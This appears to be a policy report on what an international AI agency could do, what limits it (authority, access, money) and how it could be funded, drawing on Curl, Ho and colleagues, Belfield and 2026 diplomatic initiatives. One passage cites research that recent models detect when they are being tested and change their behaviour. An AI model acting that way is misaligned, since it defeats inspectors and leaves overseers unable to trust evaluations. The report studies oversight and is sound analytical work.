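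Delegation also fails when the national regulator is weak or relies too heavily on the company. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. ICAO's standards could not make up for poor supervision in the country where the plane was built.

The United States and China would do most of the inspecting for frontier AI, because most of the developers are there. Delegating inspection to host states would therefore cost other countries little, and the United States and China could easily afford it. But the international body would have no control over a host state that chose not to inspect.

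### Curl's argument about political feasibility

In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and concluded that money is often not what limits them. Countries may refuse to give up decisions about a technology they consider vital to their power. Some have preferred a loose network of national AI institutes, in which each government decides what its own institute does and how much to spend. Making that network more formal would mean overcoming geopolitical barriers, and Curl doubts that extra funding would help.

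Enforcement is also difficult because many companies, universities and governments develop AI, and an inspectorate could not watch them all. It could concentrate on the most capable models, which Curl says about 40 companies develop, but the rules might then protect those companies from new competitors. It could also regulate the specialised chips that AI needs. But Curl notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate their supply chain, and such countries can already set standards with a few allies and restrict exports. They would gain little by handing that power to an international body. Taiwan, which he leaves out, makes most of the advanced chips and is not a UN member.

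He argues only that money cannot buy a government's consent to coordination or inspection, which is more convincing than a claim that funding is unimportant. He thinks a body without a sound funding plan would struggle to do anything. He also expects scientific reports on AI to need far more frequent updates than the IPCC's, which come out every five to seven years, so the experts would probably need to be paid.

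The treaties on chemical and biological weapons differ first because states gave them different powers, and their budgets followed from that decision. Both ban a whole class of weapons, but states gave the OPCW, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, a right to inspect and gave the Biological Weapons Convention no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while the convention was in force, until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it feared that companies' trade secrets would be exposed.

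The same reasoning suggests that money would be the easier part for AI. If states gave the UN the right to test every frontier model but no funds to do it, an institute as large as AISI would add about $89 million a year to the UN's costs, or 2.6 per cent of its regular budget. The American share would be about $20 million, less than the administration has requested for its own testing centre. Governments that had agreed to such intrusive inspections would be unlikely to abandon them over that amount.

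### What the United States objects to

Infocom reports that the United States voted against the Scientific Panel's membership in February 2026 and that its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate. She said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and wanted the UN to focus on core tasks such as peace and security. She also warned that attempts to regulate AI could hold back tools that will shape competition between states. President Trump favours as little regulation as possible, and his administration fears that a patchwork of rules would slow American companies in their race with China.

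The United States takes a similar view of bodies it supports. In its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025), it backed zero nominal growth in the OPCW's budget, meaning no increase even for inflation, and wanted the money to serve the organisation's "core mission". So the United States can accept an international inspectorate when it agrees with the purpose, even if it keeps the budget tight.

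There is a serious case for leaving AI to national governments and voluntary agreements. The US government can give a company an order within days, as it did to Anthropic in June, without persuading 192 other states. Outsiders such as METR have also seen more inside a company through voluntary agreements than through any UN text. Most governments that would vote on a UN rule have no frontier developers and lack the staff to inspect one.

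The main objection to national control is that people outside the host state have no say. An American agency answers to American politicians, and may care less about an AI agent that gets into an Australian government website than one that gets into an American one. The US government can also cut off access that other countries already have, as British testers found in 2026. National control is adequate only if the host state takes harm abroad about as seriously as harm at home, and other governments can do little to ensure that.

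### China and the states that want UN rules

China, Russia and America's European allies all voted for the Panel's membership. China also sponsored a 2024 General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A UN forum probably suits China better than a group of chip-making American allies, which would exclude it.

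None of these steps commits China to let foreign inspectors into its companies, so it has given up little so far by supporting the UN. A proposal for binding inspections would test its position much better, particularly if the inspectors could also enter American laboratories.

Other governments have asked for more, but their proposals differ. The newsletter Regroup Playbook lists those made at the General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, and Singapore wanted a framework convention, which would set out general duties and leave the details for later. Germany and Singapore called for mandatory testing and incident reporting, Britain for global principles, and Austria for a legal instrument on autonomous weapons. More than 30 countries backed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that called for human control over AI and asked governments to explore whether a new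 institution was needed.

A treaty among these countries would not bind the United States or China unless they joined. It could still affect American companies that sell there, as the EU's AI Act does. A larger group of markets would be harder for a company to abandon.

The history of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives some reason to hope that the United States may accept common rules for AI on narrow technical matters, such as how to describe an incident, that do not restrict commercial competition. At the 1944 Chicago conference that led to ICAO's creation, the United States wanted airlines to compete freely, while Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. They never settled that dispute, and countries negotiated landing rights in separate deals. But delegates agreed on standards for weather reports, air traffic control and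 pilots' licences.

### When unpaid dues are a political decision

Governments often use funding to exert political pressure, although Curl treats money and politics as separate barriers. The United States owes the UN over $4 billion and has withheld some contributions partly for ideological reasons. A government that dislikes a UN programme can weaken it by paying late, without having to win a vote.

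This can badly damage a small organisation such as the IPCC, which received CHF 3.8 million in 2025 but spent CHF 6.9 million. If contributions stay at that level and it spends as planned, its cash will run out by the end of 2028, before it has finished its current round of reports. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* says the IPCC's trust fund has shrunk partly because of the loss of American money. According to PINA, the IPCC had received only 19 per cent of its approved 2026 budget by the time of that year's climate meetings in Bonn.

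The IPCC's 2025 contributions fall CHF 5 million short of its planned spending for 2026, a gap any large government could cover alone. IISD's *Amid Financial Pressures, IPCC Unable to Find Common Ground on AR7 Timeline* (2026) reports that IPCC members also could not agree on when the reports should come out. More money would keep the IPCC running but would not settle that disagreement.

The IAEA has more power but is also short of money. Its members refused an increase to cover inflation, which would have added €51 million over two years, although it supervises a record amount of nuclear material. The EU has complained that €124.2 million in contributions is still unpaid, equal to nearly a third of the dues for 2025. In its statement on the 2027 budget, the EU also said it expects the agency's inspections to need more money. Once an inspectorate has legal duties, a shortage of funds can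 directly reduce how much it checks.

Even with more money, inspectors cannot check sites they have no access to. In June, the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told its board that the agency had stopped all inspections in Iran in February because of the military conflict (IAEA, 2026). It had since returned to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr but to no other declared site. Inspectors did have access to Iran in 2002, but it was an opposition group that exposed the country's secret nuclear programme that year.

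The IMO had received almost all its dues by October 2025, but its members still put off a decision that month on charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had campaigned hard against the plan. Unlike the IPCC, the IMO could pay its bills, but it could not act without its members' agreement.

### Faster change and private knowledge

Aircraft and reactors stay in service for decades, so a standard that takes several years to write can still be useful. ICAO's current budget, approved in October 2025, runs to the end of 2028, by which time AI developers will probably have released many new models. An international AI body would therefore need more staff than ICAO's example suggests, or standards that do not depend on a particular model. For example, a duty to report incidents within a few days might last much longer than a list of tests. National institutes could choose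 the tests and change them as models improve.

It also matters that companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since the OPCW regularly visits private chemical plants. Aviation regulators also learn from pilots, airlines and manufacturers, who can report near misses without fear that a court will use the reports against them, though regulators can still punish gross negligence. Regroup Playbook points out that the same protection might encourage AI developers to be open about failures. It would cost little, but a legislature would have to grant it.

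Inspectors may struggle to evaluate AI even when they have access to it. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight only works if the overseer can evaluate what it oversees. Recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and he doubts that full access to a model's internal data solves this. The paper rests on his own ratings of six cases, and he presents its patterns as hypotheses. But if he is right, some of the money would be better spent on research into testing than on more inspectors using today's methods.

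### Counting chips instead of uranium

Nuclear inspectors track material that they can measure. They take the amount at a site at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what they measure. For example, a plant that starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15 should have 105. If inspectors find only 97, eight kilograms are missing, which is about the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb.

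This method does not work for an AI model, because someone can copy the model and leave the original in place. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verifying a comprehensive ban on AI was practically impossible. He cited the secrecy of advanced projects, the number of users and how easily AI spreads into other systems. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found similar objections.

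But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which are physical objects. Several of the works in Hatz's review propose controlling their supply much as states control the material for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could compare the number of chips a company has bought with the number at its declared sites. If it had bought 200,000 and declared 190,000, they could ask about the other 10,000. Data centres as big as those planned for Meta in Louisiana and Texas are also hard to hide, because they need large buildings, cooling equipment and a great deal of electricity.

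Inspectors who counted a company's chips would know how much it could train, but not what it had trained. From outside, a data centre used to train a dangerous model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also need the company's computing records or equipment that monitors the chips. After training, a copy of the model can run on far fewer machines. Chip inspections are therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on the largest training runs than to enforcing Kozyulin's comprehensive ban or rules on how people use AI.

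Inspections of AI data centres would depend more on politics than on money, because the United States and China would have to let the inspectors in. A few hundred inspectors would cost little compared with the data centres, and the IAEA does all its nuclear verification on about $200 million a year.

### The tighter limit for each task

The answer changes once a body has legal powers over AI companies, as the EU's AI Office does and the UN does not.

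| Task | Tighter limit for the UN | Tighter limit for the EU's AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | **Authority.** Members can agree on texts, but host states do not have to accept binding rules. | **Money.** The law exists, but companies can afford more experts to help write the standards under it. |
| Obtaining information | **Access.** The Scientific Panel sees only what others publish or choose to share. | **Money.** The office can demand answers but needs staff to find incidents that companies missed. |
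| Testing models | **Access.** A larger budget would not make a company or its host state hand over a closed model. | **Money.** The office can require access but needs testers, computing power and secure premises. |
| Enforcing | **Authority.** The UN cannot fine a company or withdraw its model from a market. | **Money**, up to a point. More staff would raise the chance of a fine, but only a change in the law could raise the maximum. |

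## Proposals for an international AI agency and their cost

The cost of an international AI agency would depend on its job. An agency that only published reports could cost a few million dollars a year. Inspecting companies would probably cost tens or hundreds of millions, and training frontier models would cost far more than the $3 billion a year that governments spend on the International Space Station, possibly over $10 billion. Few proposals for an agency include a cost estimate. By November 2026, governments had promised only to look into creating one.

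### How Curl estimated the cost

In 2024, Curl criticised proposals for an international AI organisation for often leaving out funding. He collected the recent yearly budgets of 20 international organisations, sorted them into six groups by function, and used each group as a guide to what an AI organisation with the same function would cost. The cheapest function is the kind of work done by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which costs about $10 million a year.

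| Function | Curl's range, per year | A sum from 2026, for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | IPCC: $11 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | ICAO: $86 million |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | IAEA: $520 million |
| Crisis response | $100 million–1 billion | Britain's unit for rogue AI agents: $54 million |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion | Four companies' capital expenditure: $730 billion |
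| Benefit sharing | $1–10 billion | Guterres's proposed fund: $3 billion in total |

The ranges reflect what states have been willing to pay for in other fields. Curl calls these existing budgets "imperfect proxies", and he did not add up the salaries, computing power and secure premises that an AI body would need. His figures are precise enough to distinguish a $10 million proposal from a $1 billion one, but not to set a budget. They date from October 2024, and the four largest investors plan to spend about three times as much in 2026 as they did that year.

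### Reporting evidence

The cheapest kind of agency collects what scientists know and reports it to governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls this a Commission on Frontier AI and describes three other models, one each to set standards, research safety and spread access to AI. Three of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind and two for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor, so people close to the companies were designing international bodies two years before the UN created its Panel.

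The Commission would bring experts together to assess the evidence and publish what they agree on, which would need no power over companies. Ho and colleagues saw two problems: there was little research on the risks of advanced AI, and governments might press the experts to favour national interests. By comparison, a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and could draw on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues suggested borrowing the IPCC's rule that reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the General Assembly later gave its Scientific Panel much the same rule.

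The UN has therefore largely built this model, for less than Curl's minimum of $5 million. Assuming ten borrowed staff, as before, the Panel's staff, one meeting and one report would cost about $2.2 million a year. This excludes pay for the 40 members, although Curl thinks such experts would need it. If the UN paid all 40 for half their time at ODET's average rate, the total would rise to about $6 million, less than a quarter of what Meta spent on lobbying the US government in 2025.

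More money may not improve the reports' predictions of what AI will do. Curl points out that climate scientists have sophisticated models of the planet, while forecasts of AI are varied and subjective. Ho and colleagues thought that smaller, less formal advisory panels might be needed because AI is changing so fast.

### Coordinating policy

A coordinating body helps governments agree on common policy, and it can be very small. Since 2023 governments have met at a series of AI summits, with each host country supplying the staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a permanent secretariat to continue the work between summits and check whether companies have kept their promises. A secretariat of twenty people would cost about $4 million a year at ODET's cost per employee. Curl's minimum of $50 million is a better fit for a full standards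 organisation such as ICAO.

In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) presents this as a proposal for a new body, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared to the IAEA, but the leaders only asked governments to explore the idea. Their call included no budget or date.

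Reports also differ on how many countries signed. *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* (DCNews) gives 22 states, but *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The text stayed open for others to sign, and more than 30 countries eventually backed it. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

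The two sponsors had different bodies in mind. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he personally preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it was tied to the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the idea, since smaller groups are more focused.

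The word "explore" probably made the document easier to sign, because it left open where the institution would sit, what it could do and who would pay for it. A UN agency could include every country and require them all to contribute, but the United States would oppose it and some members would pay late. A G7 body might start sooner, but it would exclude China, which has proposed its own AI organisation.

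Guterres welcomed the call the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The next step came outside the UN. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting of about 50 participants, some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the participants included the leaders of eight countries, the US Treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, among them Altman and Amodei.

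The meeting produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the Finnish and Norwegian text as groundwork. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color, they also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. On a new institution, they promised only to study a "specific mechanism" for international cooperation, which is less than Finland and Norway had asked for. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

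Still, a member of the US cabinet attended, seven weeks after Kratsios warned the Security Council about global governance. The US government may find it easier to discuss common tests with allies and companies than to accept a UN body, although attending a meeting does not commit it to an agency.

Since then, governments have mostly worked on linking their national institutes. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and has offered AISI's expertise. According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wanted more exchanges on assessing risk but said states could monitor models in different ways. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers who met on 12 November agreed to explore sharing testing methods between AISI and AI Norway. Such a network needs little new money and no treaty,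 but a country without an institute gets much less from it, and most countries don't have one.

### Setting and checking standards

An agency that checks compliance needs staff and states that accept its findings. Ho and colleagues describe several levels of checking in their second model, the Advanced AI Governance Organization. At the mildest level, states or companies would report on their own compliance. A stronger agency would review each country's regulation, and the most intrusive would detect and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as the checks become more intrusive.

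Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, developed the middle version with other colleagues in a separate 2023 paper. Their International AI Organisation would certify that a jurisdiction regulates AI to the agreed standard and leave oversight of companies to that jurisdiction's regulator, much as ICAO does with airlines. Ho and colleagues suggest that other states could enforce the standard by refusing to import AI from countries without a certificate.

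Certification would be cheap. If six reviewers spent three months on each country, a review would cost about $294,000 at ODET's rate, and 30 reviews a year would cost just under $9 million. But a certificate would be no more reliable than the national regulator behind it, and the threat to refuse imports may not be credible, because a country whose hospitals and offices relied on American models would badly hurt itself by banning those models.

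Other people want an agency that examines the companies directly. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which Ho and colleagues cite, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an international authority over the most powerful AI projects. It would inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. The three did not say who would pay for it. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, the French official in charge of the 2025 Paris AI summit, wanted a World AI Organization with binding standards and audits.

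Belfield's own International AI Agency would have three jobs, borrowed from the IAEA: developing safety standards, checking compliance, and promoting research and access to AI. It would grow in five stages:

1. National AI institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and divide the work.
3. Governments agree on common standards at the AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether companies and states comply.
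5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Monitoring could start simply, with someone checking that companies have published the safety policies they promised. Later the agency could monitor chips remotely by sending cryptographic puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The agency would not learn what the chip was computing. Inspectors would then need to visit only a sample of chips to check for tampering, which should reduce companies' fears for their trade secrets.

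Belfield expects the last stage to take a long time. The IAEA opened in 1957, but states didn't agree on its inspection model until the early 1970s. A similar delay for AI would put the first full inspections around 2040, even if states founded the agency immediately.

Critics of an international AI agency argue that states do not agree on the danger of frontier AI as they did on the danger of nuclear technology in 1957. Belfield replied in 2024 that tests of new models would provide the evidence. Tests and incidents have since provided much of it, and the Security Council has held a meeting on the risks. The American government still rejects global governance of AI, so better evidence may be necessary to create an agency but has not been enough.

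Belfield does not estimate what his agency would cost. The cost of inspection depends mostly on how many companies the agency covers and what it pays its staff. Belfield thinks regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies, while Curl counted about 40 that develop the most capable models. If the agency kept 12 people at each company, twice as many as METR has at Anthropic, its yearly pay bill would be as follows:

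| Companies covered | At ODET's rate ($196,000 a person) | At $1 million a person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $24 million | $120 million |
| 40 | $94 million | $480 million |

The agency would also have to pay for a headquarters, computing power and secure premises. Three of the four results fall within Curl's range of $50–500 million without these costs, and adding them would probably bring the smallest into the range too.

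The right-hand column is less likely, because AISI has hired good people for much less than the companies pay. But it shows how the AI industry's wages could push an agency past Curl's maximum. ICAO has 566.5 staff, and an agency of that size would cost over $500 million if everyone earned $1 million. The rising price of tests could do the same. If prices rise at the high end of the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found, a set of repeated tests that costs $320,000 now would in two years cost more than ICAO's whole budget.

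### Chips as a condition of membership

An inspecting agency needs a way to persuade reluctant states to join. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found to comply with its standards. The proposal is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that accept IAEA safeguards.

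Five places dominate the chip supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A register of chips could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Exporters could then audit sellers at random and require chips whose location can be checked. Each chip would answer an electronic signal, and a late reply would suggest that someone had moved it. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that these rules would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips. A country could not simply stockpile chips before breaking the rules, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

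Export controls are a cheap source of power for an international AI agency, because the exporting states already run them and would bear most of the cost of enforcing new ones. An agency with the budget of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) could therefore have real influence over a country that wanted to build frontier models, as long as the exporters followed its judgement.

The agreement would have the least influence over the United States, which has the most frontier developers and a large share of the chip supply chain. The other exporters could in theory withhold their machines and access to their factories, but they depend on the United States for their defence. The agreement might also do little about China, the second-largest producer of notable AI models. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies than include China, because China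 objects to the existing chip controls and the United States fears Chinese espionage.

Belfield acknowledges that the plan could also anger countries that buy many chips, such as Saudi Arabia, and encourage smuggling. He accepts that the case for it would be weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models without enormous amounts of computing power.

### Responding to incidents and crises

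Curl puts the cost of crisis response at $100 million to $1 billion. This would fund a body that holds widely used AI systems to stricter standards and deals with the damage when they fail. His example is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled computers around the world. He would give part of the money to existing organisations, because the World Health Organization already knows more about handling an epidemic than an AI agency would.

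In an open letter on 13 October 2026, about 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower body to set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The body would also keep a registry of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public. The signatories want companies to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight, and argue that voluntary commitments are not enough.

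An office of 25 people could probably draft the standards and run the registry for about $5 million a year. Companies would handle the expensive part, which is keeping the models contained. Above all, the office would need companies everywhere to be legally required to report incidents, since a company that stayed silent would otherwise face no penalty.

Virkkunen had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. By her own account in November, the Commission had learnt of some incidents from the press, which makes that claim hard to accept. The Act also gives the EU no right to reports about incidents that affect only countries outside it, such as Australia. A shared registry would fill that gap at little cost, and it seems the easiest of these proposals to justify financially.

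In the Paris Call, governments and companies promised to improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers promised to build ways to interrupt their models, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and clearer liability for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color. Under this arrangement, each company decides when to interrupt its own models. An international agency could make that decision only if states gave it the power by treaty, or if national regulators agreed to act on its advice.

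Investigating incidents would cost more than recording them. Britain's £40 million for its National Agentic Security Unit, which serves one country, is already half of Curl's minimum. An agency that investigated for dozens of governments could easily need $100 million.

### Joint research

Some proposals for shared research involve studying AI models, while others involve building them, which costs much more. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project in which leading researchers would work together on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would be patterned on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion project. They give no budget, but they treat safety research as a public good that would be underfunded unless states contributed together.

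The project would need access to the companies' models, though not the power to regulate. Some research, such as designing evaluations, can be done with the same kind of access customers have. Research on a model's inner workings requires the model itself, and companies might refuse to hand it over for fear that someone would copy it. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how developers build the systems. Joint appointments might reduce that problem.

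A project of this kind could cost less than Curl's minimum of $1 billion a year, judging by his own examples. America's National AI Research Resource, which is meant to give outside researchers computing power, had a planned budget of $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, produced cutting-edge research while spending $30 million a year on computing.

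The other kind of project, building frontier models, now costs more than Curl's range allows. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited Anthropic's plan to raise $5 billion over four years as a sign of the cost of staying at the frontier. That is $1.25 billion a year, which an international project near the bottom of Curl's range could have matched. Two years later Anthropic raised $13 billion in one round. Curl's maximum of $10 billion a year now equals five days of combined capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

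Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier AI models together in secure facilities. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the training to large companies or rival states. In 2024 he expected the biggest training run possible by 2030 to need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. A project with $10 billion a year would take 20 years to invest $200 billion.

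Only governments prepared to spend on a military scale, or the companies themselves, could pay for that. Curl had already warned that matching the private sector might be impossible, and noted that some proposals for an AI organisation would cost more than $100 billion in total. The partnership would also do little to regulate companies that stayed outside it. Belfield keeps it separate from his inspection agency, which seems wise, because an agency that trained its own models would be inspecting its competitors.

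### Sharing the benefits

The third institution that Ho and colleagues describe, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would help countries that the AI market serves badly. It could buy access to existing AI models at a fair price or pay developers to build suitable ones. Governments and development programmes would pool their money and work with companies, as they do in Gavi, the vaccine alliance. This is the closest the paper comes to a funding plan for any of the institutions it describes.

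Curl bases his range of $1–10 billion partly on Gavi and the Global Fund, which have to buy expensive medical supplies. He thinks sharing AI could be much cheaper if it meant subsidising access to models or adapting them slightly for local use. It would quickly become expensive if the agency also had to bring reliable internet to places that lack it.

Proposals for benefit sharing more often include a cost estimate. Guterres's $3 billion fund would spend between $750 million and $1.5 billion a year if it lasted the two to four years he had in mind, which is close to Curl's minimum. Although he specified an amount, the fund has not attracted donors. The French initiatives that Belfield described included a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing power in developing countries.

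Ho and colleagues are also unsure that the Collaborative would be a good way to help poorer countries, which often lack the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Another difficulty is that a general-purpose model can be misused in any country that receives it. They suggest excluding states likely to use AI for hostile purposes, or sharing the technology only with states that accept safety rules.

That condition links benefit sharing to inspection. The IAEA both inspects its members and helps them use nuclear technology, and 178 of the UN's 193 members have joined. Belfield wants his AI agency to do both as well. If Curl's ranges are right, the benefits would cost about 20 times as much as the inspections, at both the low and high ends. An agency that needed the consent of every UN member might have to pay for those benefits. One that inspected only the few countries with frontier developers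 could avoid most of that cost, but it would have much less to offer other countries.

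## Ways to fund an international AI agency

An agency that inspected frontier AI companies could cost $300 million a year, slightly above the middle of Curl's range for a body that enforces standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together invest that much in under four hours. But the agency would have to get its money from governments or companies that may dislike its decisions, and those that could stop paying would have some power over it.

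Curl proposes five principles for funding an agency of this kind:

1. The formula for members' dues should align their incentives with the agency's.
2. Members who can't pay should get flexible terms, but the agency should be able to penalise non-payment.
3. The agency should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost every voluntary contribution.
4. It should have formal rules for accepting earmarked gifts.
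5. It should earn some money itself to help cover its running costs.

The test of core functions is the hardest to pass. Curl notes that the International Organization for Migration relied on voluntary contributions for 95 per cent of its 2024 budget. An AI inspectorate funded this way would have to stop inspecting if its donors stopped contributing.

### Assessed contributions

If the agency used the UN's scale of assessments, the United States would owe $66 million of the $300 million, China about $60 million, India about $3.3 million and the smallest members $3,000 each.

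If the United States refused to pay its $66 million, the agency would have $234 million. The other members would have to pay 28 per cent more to make up the difference, or the agency would have to do less. Curl's test covers only voluntary money, but American arrears at the UN show that a legal duty to pay does not guarantee payment. A stricter test would be whether the agency could still do its core work after losing its largest contributor. If the United States stayed out altogether, the agency's lack of access to American companies would matter more than the lost money.

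Some international bodies base their dues on a measure tied to their work instead of national income. The IMO uses fleet tonnage, and the World Trade Organization uses each member's share of international trade. Curl likes these formulas because the countries that benefit most also pay most. He suggests that a joint AI research body could charge by the number of researchers from each country. At CERN, Italy would then pay more than Germany, despite having a smaller economy, because it accounts for 16.1 per cent of the personnel and Germany for 9.3 per cent.

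An inspectorate could charge each country according to its share of notable AI models. Based on the Scientific Panel's count for 2025, the United States would owe about $165 million, China $98 million and everyone else $36 million. If the United States refused to pay, the agency would lose more than half its budget instead of about a fifth. Curl would cap each member's share, which would limit that loss but weaken the link between what a country pays and its share of models.

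Such a formula is also unlikely to align anyone's incentives. A shipping nation benefits from the IMO because foreign ports accept ships that meet its standards. A country with many AI developers would pay the most for inspectors who might slow those developers down, while much of the benefit would go to people abroad. The formula would work better if passing an inspection gave companies access to foreign markets.

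Curl points to CERN's treatment of Greece as a model for handling members who can't pay. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its CERN fees. CERN suspended the fees and let Greece remain a member. Organisations usually withhold some benefit of membership from countries that don't pay. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, for example, and the ITU stops providing technical assistance.

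Curl suggests that an AI agency could withhold reports, evaluations, computing power or emergency help from countries that don't pay. This might persuade a small state that needs the help, but the United States would have less to lose because it has its own testing centre and most of the developers. Withholding a warning about a dangerous model could also harm people in countries that had paid, so withholding votes and research computing seems safer.

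### Voluntary contributions

The World Health Organization (WHO) gets more than 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions, according to Curl. If the AI agency had the same mix and lost all its voluntary contributions, it would have $75 million a year. At ODET's cost per employee, that would pay for 12 inspectors at each of ten companies, with money left for premises and computing, but not for 12 at each of 40 companies. The agency would therefore pass Curl's test only if it limited its inspections to what the $75 million could fund and used voluntary contributions for other work, such as one-off reports.

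Dependence on donors can also affect decisions. Curl writes that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. This is hard to prove, and China was not one of the WHO's two largest donors shortly before the pandemic. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) reports that the two largest in 2018–2019 were the United States, which gave $893 million, and the Gates Foundation, which gave $531 million. But an AI agency would face the same suspicion whenever it made a decision about a donor's companies.

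The main advantage of private donors is speed. Harris and Deb want donors to set up an interim institution immediately, without waiting for governments, and perhaps hand it over to the UN after three years. It would employ 50 to 60 experts to help legislators draft AI laws, coordinate technical standards and test ideas such as a licensing system. They estimate that it would cost tens of millions of dollars over the three years. That seems about right, since 60 people at ODET's rate would cost $35 million.

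One precedent for private funding is the $1 billion that Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, promised to the UN in 1997, while the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. He first wanted to pay off the American debt, but the money went through a new charity, the United Nations Foundation, which has since attracted hundreds of millions of dollars from other donors.

Philanthropy could start a small institution but probably couldn't sustain an inspectorate. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. All governance and policy work therefore received roughly $17 million a year, or 6 per cent of what the agency would need. The figure is a rough minimum and giving may have grown, but it would have to grow many times over to cover the agency's needs. Deb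 worked for Omidyar Network, the kind of donor they have in mind.

For earmarked gifts, Curl recommends rules proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas. An organisation would require a minimum number of donors for each project, cap the share any one donor can provide, and decide in advance which conditions it will accept. A donor could restrict its money to vaccines, for example, but not to vaccines made in its own country. An AI agency might accept money for testing cyber risks but refuse money for testing one named company.

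The UN's Scientific Panel would fail a strict version of these rules. Its preliminary report named four donors, so at least one must have given a quarter or more of the donated money. If no donor could give more than 10 per cent, the Panel would have needed at least ten donors.

### Fees for services

An organisation can also raise money by selling products or services. According to Curl, the ITU got 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget from activities such as selling publications and charging for radio filings. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) got nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on the sale of standards. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets an even larger share this way, because its filing system lets companies seek legal protection in many countries at once.

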